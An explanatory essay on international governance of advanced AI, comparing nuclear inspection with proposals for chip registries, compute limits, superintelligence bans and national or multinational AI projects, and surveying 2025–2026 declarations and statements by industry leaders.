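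In September 2025, a group of scientists and politicians published the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that no AI may cross. More than 200 prominent people signed, including ten Nobel laureates, according to MLex's *Global 'red lines' on AI essential, say industry leaders, politicians, laureates* (2025). The French Center for AI Safety (2025) argued in the press release that fragmented national efforts could not manage a technology that crosses borders. By early December governments had signed several declarations, but no treaty setting such limits.

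### How nuclear inspection works

The usual model for an international regulator is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957. Most countries have promised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 not to build nuclear weapons, and they let the agency check.

Each country declares its nuclear material and the sites that hold it to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Inspectors check the records against the material, seal containers, install cameras and take swabs that can reveal traces of enriched uranium. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and aims to detect the loss of that much within about a month if the plutonium is ready for use in a weapon. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside its declared sites. The agency responded with an additional agreement that also gives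 inspectors access to undeclared places in countries that accept it.

If a country can't explain a discrepancy, the agency's 35-government board can report it to the United Nations Security Council. Only the Council can order every country to impose sanctions, and any of its five permanent members can veto them. The board reported Iran in 2006, and the Council imposed sanctions that December. It reported North Korea in 1993, after inspectors found that the country's account of its plutonium was inconsistent. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The inspectors had found the discrepancy but had no power to stop the programme, and the governments that did have power couldn't agree on how to use it.

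### Counting chips

Belfield describes an International AI Agency that would grow out of the existing network of government AI safety institutes. It would count computer chips, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) counts plutonium. National regulators would approve large training runs in their own countries, and the agency would check that they did so properly. It would also share the benefits of AI, as the IAEA helps countries use nuclear medicine and power.

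| Step | Nuclear material | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Declare | Countries list their material and sites | Countries list their advanced chips, large data centres and planned training runs |
| Check | Inspectors weigh material and examine seals, cameras and swabs | Inspectors check serial numbers, power use and records of what the chips were doing |
| Respond | The board reports a country to the Security Council | Other countries stop selling it chips |

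Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement as a counterpart to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Every advanced chip would have a unique identity in a registry, and auditors would check a random sample to confirm that the chips were where their owners claimed. A country without a certified system of regulation couldn't import any. The import ban would give the agency a penalty that doesn't depend on the Security Council, at least while a few friendly countries make nearly all the best chips.

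Inspectors would also need to know what the chips were doing, since the same data centre can be used to train a new model or answer customers' questions. Belfield suggests anonymised usage reports and having an auditor send a mathematical puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A chip that is secretly busy with a training run will answer late. The auditor learns that the chip was busy but not what it was computing, so a company wouldn't have to reveal its methods.

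One can roughly estimate how visible a frontier training run is. An Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip of the mid-2020s, performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second during training.

10^26 operations ÷ (4 × 10^14 per second) = 2.5 × 10^11 seconds on one chip

That equals running about 29,000 chips for 100 days. The chips would draw roughly 40 megawatts, as much as a small town. If a country had 2 million registered chips and diverted 29,000 of them, auditors who checked 1,000 at random would almost certainly find some missing.

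### Where the comparison breaks down

If better algorithms halve the necessary computation every year, after four years the same training run would need only about 1,800 chips and 2.5 megawatts, which a government could hide in an ordinary factory. The auditors who checked 1,000 chips would have only a 59% chance of finding even one missing. Checking about 5,000 would bring that back to 99%, but they would have to check more each year. Nuclear inspectors don't have this problem, because the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb doesn't keep falling in this way. Belfield accepts that big algorithmic improvements, or methods for spreading a training run over many small sites, would greatly weaken his proposal.

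But the largest training runs may keep growing. Belfield estimated in 2024 that a run of 2 × 10^29 operations would be possible by 2030, using tens of millions of chips, too many to hide. An agency might therefore be able to monitor the first company to approach superintelligence, even if it couldn't monitor everyone who did the same a few years later.

Copying a model's weights is a harder problem because, unlike stealing plutonium, it leaves nothing missing. The copy also runs on far fewer chips than the training needed. Counting chips can therefore slow the creation of new models but can't recover a stolen one, so an AI agency would also have to inspect companies' security. In 2024, Belfield reported that no company met even the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND. A company at that level could probably stop criminal hackers and disloyal employees, but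 not a capable foreign state.

The nuclear bargain also depends on a difference between reactors and bombs. Power stations typically use uranium enriched to about 5%, while bomb-makers want about 90%, so a country can generate nuclear power without having material for a weapon. The safe and dangerous uses of a general-purpose AI model can't be separated in this way, because the skills that make it good at designing medicines could also make it good at designing viruses. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also let five countries keep their nuclear weapons. An AI treaty that exempted the two strongest powers would exempt the United States and China, where most frontier developers are.

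The treaty that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in 1987 is a better precedent for these two countries. It banned a class of missiles, and the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's bases while they destroyed 2,692 missiles. Neither country had to trust a world agency or give up its other weapons. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew and accused Russia of cheating. A similar agreement on AI could begin with two governments and a list of large data centres.

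### Altman's appeals and the governments' reply

OpenAI suggested an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency for superintelligence in 2023, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, returned to the idea at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, according to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). In June he told the G7 leaders, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine" (The Star's *OpenAI chief tells G7 to 'not cede responsibilities' to AI giants* (2026)). Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026) reported that the AI executives and heads of state discussed an international forum for standards, perhaps led by the United States.

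Altman described this forum in the Financial Times on July 1, writing that "citizens and their elected representatives must make the rules" (quoted in Reece, 2026). Government representatives and independent experts would agree on standards and analyse the risks of new models. Countries and companies that followed the rules would get access to the technology. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) called enforcement "the open question", since outsiders can see little of what happens inside a data centre.

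Access is a useful reward for a country with no frontier developer, but it gives the forum little influence over OpenAI or China, which build their own models. The forum would therefore have less power over the companies most likely to build a superintelligence than the inspectorate OpenAI proposed in 2023.

On September 23 Altman and Amodei addressed the Security Council. Altman asked for international standards, "accurate and speedy" reports of incidents, and secure channels for companies and governments to share them. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) noted that both companies had released new models in the week or so since they first called for a slower pace. BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) reported that Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian AI scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific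 panel on AI, told the Council that the dangers were "real and imminent". But President Trump had told the General Assembly a day earlier that the United States "rejects" global regulation of AI. China has plans for an alternative set of institutions, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026).

Leaders and ministers of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, September 21, 2026). It calls on companies to develop safety protocols with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, and on governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also calls on UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring countries together when AI crosses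 a capability threshold.

By the next day the list had grown to 21 countries. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, pointed out that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were missing, although Prime Minister Andy Burnham hoped to broker a global agreement during Britain's G20 presidency. Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026) counted 26 countries by September 25, still without the United States or China.

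The call creates no legal duties. A government could sign it, spend a year exploring an institution and decide against one without breaking its commitment. The "mandatory" tests are only meant for companies to include in their protocols, so they would become compulsory only where a country passed a law. Still, the third request lists the main functions of an AI agency, and leaders from Kenya, Singapore and Germany signed the call.

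The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) uses firmer language. Six governments, including France this time, signed it on November 9 with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and seven other companies. Google, Meta and xAI were not among the signatories. The signatories promised to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models, publish their non-sensitive results in a standard format, and maintain "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. The compliance promise adds little in countries whose authorities have set no standards, but a shared format for results would help any future agency compare tests across countries.

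Altman was less settled in private. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reported in October that he had described three possible outcomes to his staff. Huxiu's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026) summarises them as an agency like the IAEA, a merger of the main laboratories, and one company so far ahead that it could stop all the others. Altman favoured the agency and opposed a single dominant company, but he also told employees that OpenAI couldn't afford to fall behind while it waited for everyone to agree. If every company reasons this way, none will hold back until the agency exists.

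Altman and Brockman went further on November 30. They proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability, and that a company show its safeguards are sufficient before passing each limit. They also wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. But as Constantin (2026) observed in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

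One proposal suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. A model that gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight on average has a perplexity of 8, and if it improves to one in four, the score falls to 4. An inspector could calculate this with little computation on a secret collection of documents. However, the score depends on which documents the inspector chooses, and reinforcement learning can teach a model to hack computers without making it any better at predicting text. A company could therefore stay within a perplexity limit and still build something dangerous, though perplexity might work as an early warning.

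### The case for a ban

Campaigners for prohibition think all these plans start too late, because they regulate a system that nobody knows how to control. The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". A laboratory that solved the technical problem would therefore still need the public's agreement.

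The first signatories included two of the most cited AI researchers, Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, along with the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry, the former Trump strategist Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. Their variety is evidence that opposition to superintelligence crosses party lines, though celebrities' signatures don't show whether a ban would work. The statement doesn't specify who would declare a consensus or how to measure public support.

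ControlAI, a British campaign group, has tried to turn the demand into law. According to its *Campaign Statement*, the group drafted a bill with parliamentary lawyers, presented it to the prime minister's office, and wants Canada to negotiate a "trust but verify" agreement to prohibit superintelligence. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, its chief executive, Miotti (2026), urged governments to act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot". More than 60 organisations and experts have called for a broader measure, a global moratorium on all frontier AI, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*.

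Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that has warned about superintelligence since the 2000s, published the most detailed draft treaty in November 2025. The United States and China would lead it. Members would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and keep any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips in a registered, monitored facility. The treaty would also prohibit research that brought superintelligence closer or made violations harder to detect.

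The chip limit follows from the training limit. A cluster of 16 chips performs about 6.4 × 10^15 operations a second, so it would need almost five years to reach 10^24 operations. Anyone who tried to break the ban with an unregistered cluster would probably give up or get caught before then. The ban is also very strict, since 10^24 operations is one-twentieth of the computation Belfield gives for GPT-4, a 2023 model.

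### Objections to a ban

Nobody can test whether a system is superintelligent until somebody has built it, so a law that banned only "superintelligence" would be almost impossible to enforce. The draft treaty avoids this problem by banning measurable steps towards superintelligence. Drink-driving laws similarly set a blood alcohol limit instead of asking the police to decide who is an unsafe driver. Such a limit catches some harmless cases and misses some dangerous ones, and an AI ban would do the same. ControlAI's 2024 plan, *A Narrow Path*, adds bans on AI that improves other AI at machine speed and on systems that can break out of their environment. These bans address the danger more directly than a limit on computing operations, but compliance is harder to check.

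A country might also sign a ban and then break it. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. That treaty had no inspectors, and biologists can make weapons in buildings that look like ordinary vaccine factories. Large AI data centres are much easier to find, so a ban could hold for some years while training requires them, but it would get harder to enforce every year as training becomes cheaper.

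A ban on superintelligence could forgo enormous benefits. If superintelligence would save 10 million lives a year by curing diseases, a ban that delayed it by ten years would mean 100 million deaths that it could have prevented.

Lives lost to the delay: 10 × 10 million = 100 million

Reduction in extinction risk needed to balance this: 100 million ÷ 8 billion = 1.25 percentage points

If ten more years of safety research cut the risk of human extinction from 5% to 1%, the ban would save far more people than would die because cures were delayed, but if the research achieved nothing, the ban would only delay the cures. Counting future generations strengthens the case for waiting, while specialised AI for medicine, which most bans would allow, reduces the harm from waiting. The argument therefore depends on how much safer each year of delay would make the eventual system. A treaty that also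 restricted research would need to allow the safety work that makes the delay worthwhile.

OpenAI's 2023 objection that a ban would need something like global surveillance seems exaggerated for the next few years. Sixteen H100 chips cost roughly half a million dollars, and a registry of equipment that expensive would affect companies and universities, not people with laptops.

The objection becomes much stronger as algorithms improve, because governments would have to lower the chip limit until it covered ordinary computers, or stop researchers from publishing more efficient methods. American law protects much of this publication. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about encryption software, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment covers source code. Governments might be able to enforce a five-year ban by inspecting data centres alone, but a thirty-year ban could require officials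 to read scientists' drafts.

Members would also have to decide what to do about a country that refused to join. They could deny it chips, then impose sanctions, and eventually sabotage or bomb its data centres. A threat of force might deter a small country, but nobody could safely use force against a nuclear power. Unless both the United States and China joined, a ban would mostly restrain the countries least likely to build superintelligence.

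### A national project

State ownership would replace competing companies with a project that governments control. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AI as capable as people. A president couldn't simply seize OpenAI to start one. When Harry Truman took over the steel mills during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that he needed authority from Congress. The Constitution also requires the government to pay for property it takes.

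A national project would end the race between American companies, so its director could pause all work for six months without any domestic competitor gaining. But the project could make the race between countries worse. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that rivals would see such a project as a bid for permanent dominance and try to sabotage it with cyberattacks or even strikes on data centres.

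The original Manhattan Project showed little restraint. Its scientists feared that Germany would build the bomb first, but the work continued after Allied investigators learned in late 1944 that Germany was nowhere near one. Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist who left on grounds of conscience. The project was also under almost no democratic control. Truman learned its details only after he became president, and most members of Congress had voted to fund it without knowing what the money was for. Its secrecy did not stop the physicist Klaus Fuchs from passing the bomb's design to the Soviet Union.

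### Sharing the project

Governments could instead own the project jointly with companies. A private contractor runs the Los Alamos weapons laboratory for the American government, which owns the site and decides what the laboratory does. Belfield would extend a partnership like this to American allies. The partnership would begin with a pilot, grow if that succeeded, absorb the remaining private projects and finally seek agreements with adversaries. Allies would join partly to get chips they couldn't otherwise afford.

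Belfield thinks this would be safer and more legitimate than a project run by one company or one country. Several governments would have to approve a dangerous step, and an official in one could expose misuse by another. However, China would still be outside the partnership, and might react to an alliance of its rivals much as it would to a purely American project. By the time the partnership sought an agreement with China, the race could be well advanced. The companies would also have a role inside the project and a commercial interest in what it released.

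A multinational laboratory could include the rivals themselves. In 2023 Miotti and two colleagues proposed one called MAGIC, which would be the only place allowed to develop advanced AI, with a moratorium everywhere else. Altman's idea of merging the laboratories is partly similar. If every major power owned a share of the result, each would have much less reason to fear that another would get there first. The ban on other developers is essential, because without it the laboratory would be just one more competitor. CFG's *Frontier AI Initiative* describes a non-profit project that France, Germany and the European Commission planned for early 2026 to develop more reliable models. The project might do valuable safety research, but it wouldn't prevent others from developing advanced AI.

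Rival countries have built physics laboratories together before. The United States, China and Russia are all partners in ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France. ITER is many years late, though slow progress might even be an advantage in developing superintelligence. But ITER's partners share their results, while a superintelligence laboratory would have to keep its model weights secret from the governments that supplied its staff.

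| | Racing | Secrecy | Accountability | Concentration of power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National project | Ends at home, may worsen abroad | High, with military classification | To one government, often to a few officials | Very high, in one state |
| Allied partnership | Ends among members, continues with outsiders | High, but several governments know | To several governments and their voters | High, in one alliance |
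| Multinational laboratory with a ban elsewhere | Nearly ends, if every major power joins and the ban holds | High for weights, lower for safety results | To many governments, some of them undemocratic | Very high in one institution, though many states share control |

Disagreement over who must make concessions first could prevent a multinational laboratory from opening. In 1946 the United States proposed that an international authority take control of dangerous nuclear activities, from uranium mines to processing plants. The United States offered to give up its bombs once the system was working, but the Soviet Union wanted them destroyed first, and the plan failed. Today the United States would be just as reluctant to hand over its best models before inspectors had proved that China had no secret project, and China would be unlikely to open its data centres while American companies pulled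 further ahead. The two countries could reduce this problem by taking small steps together, such as a joint count of chips followed by a month-long pause on the largest training runs.

Any of these projects would also need a separate safety authority. The US Atomic Energy Commission, created in 1946, built nuclear weapons and later both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Critics argued that its support for the industry made it a weak regulator, and in 1974 Congress gave the regulation to a new agency. The directors of a state-owned superintelligence project would be even more tempted to approve their own work, especially if they believed that a rival was close behind. The project's inspectors should therefore report to someone outside it and have their own budget and the power to switch the system off.
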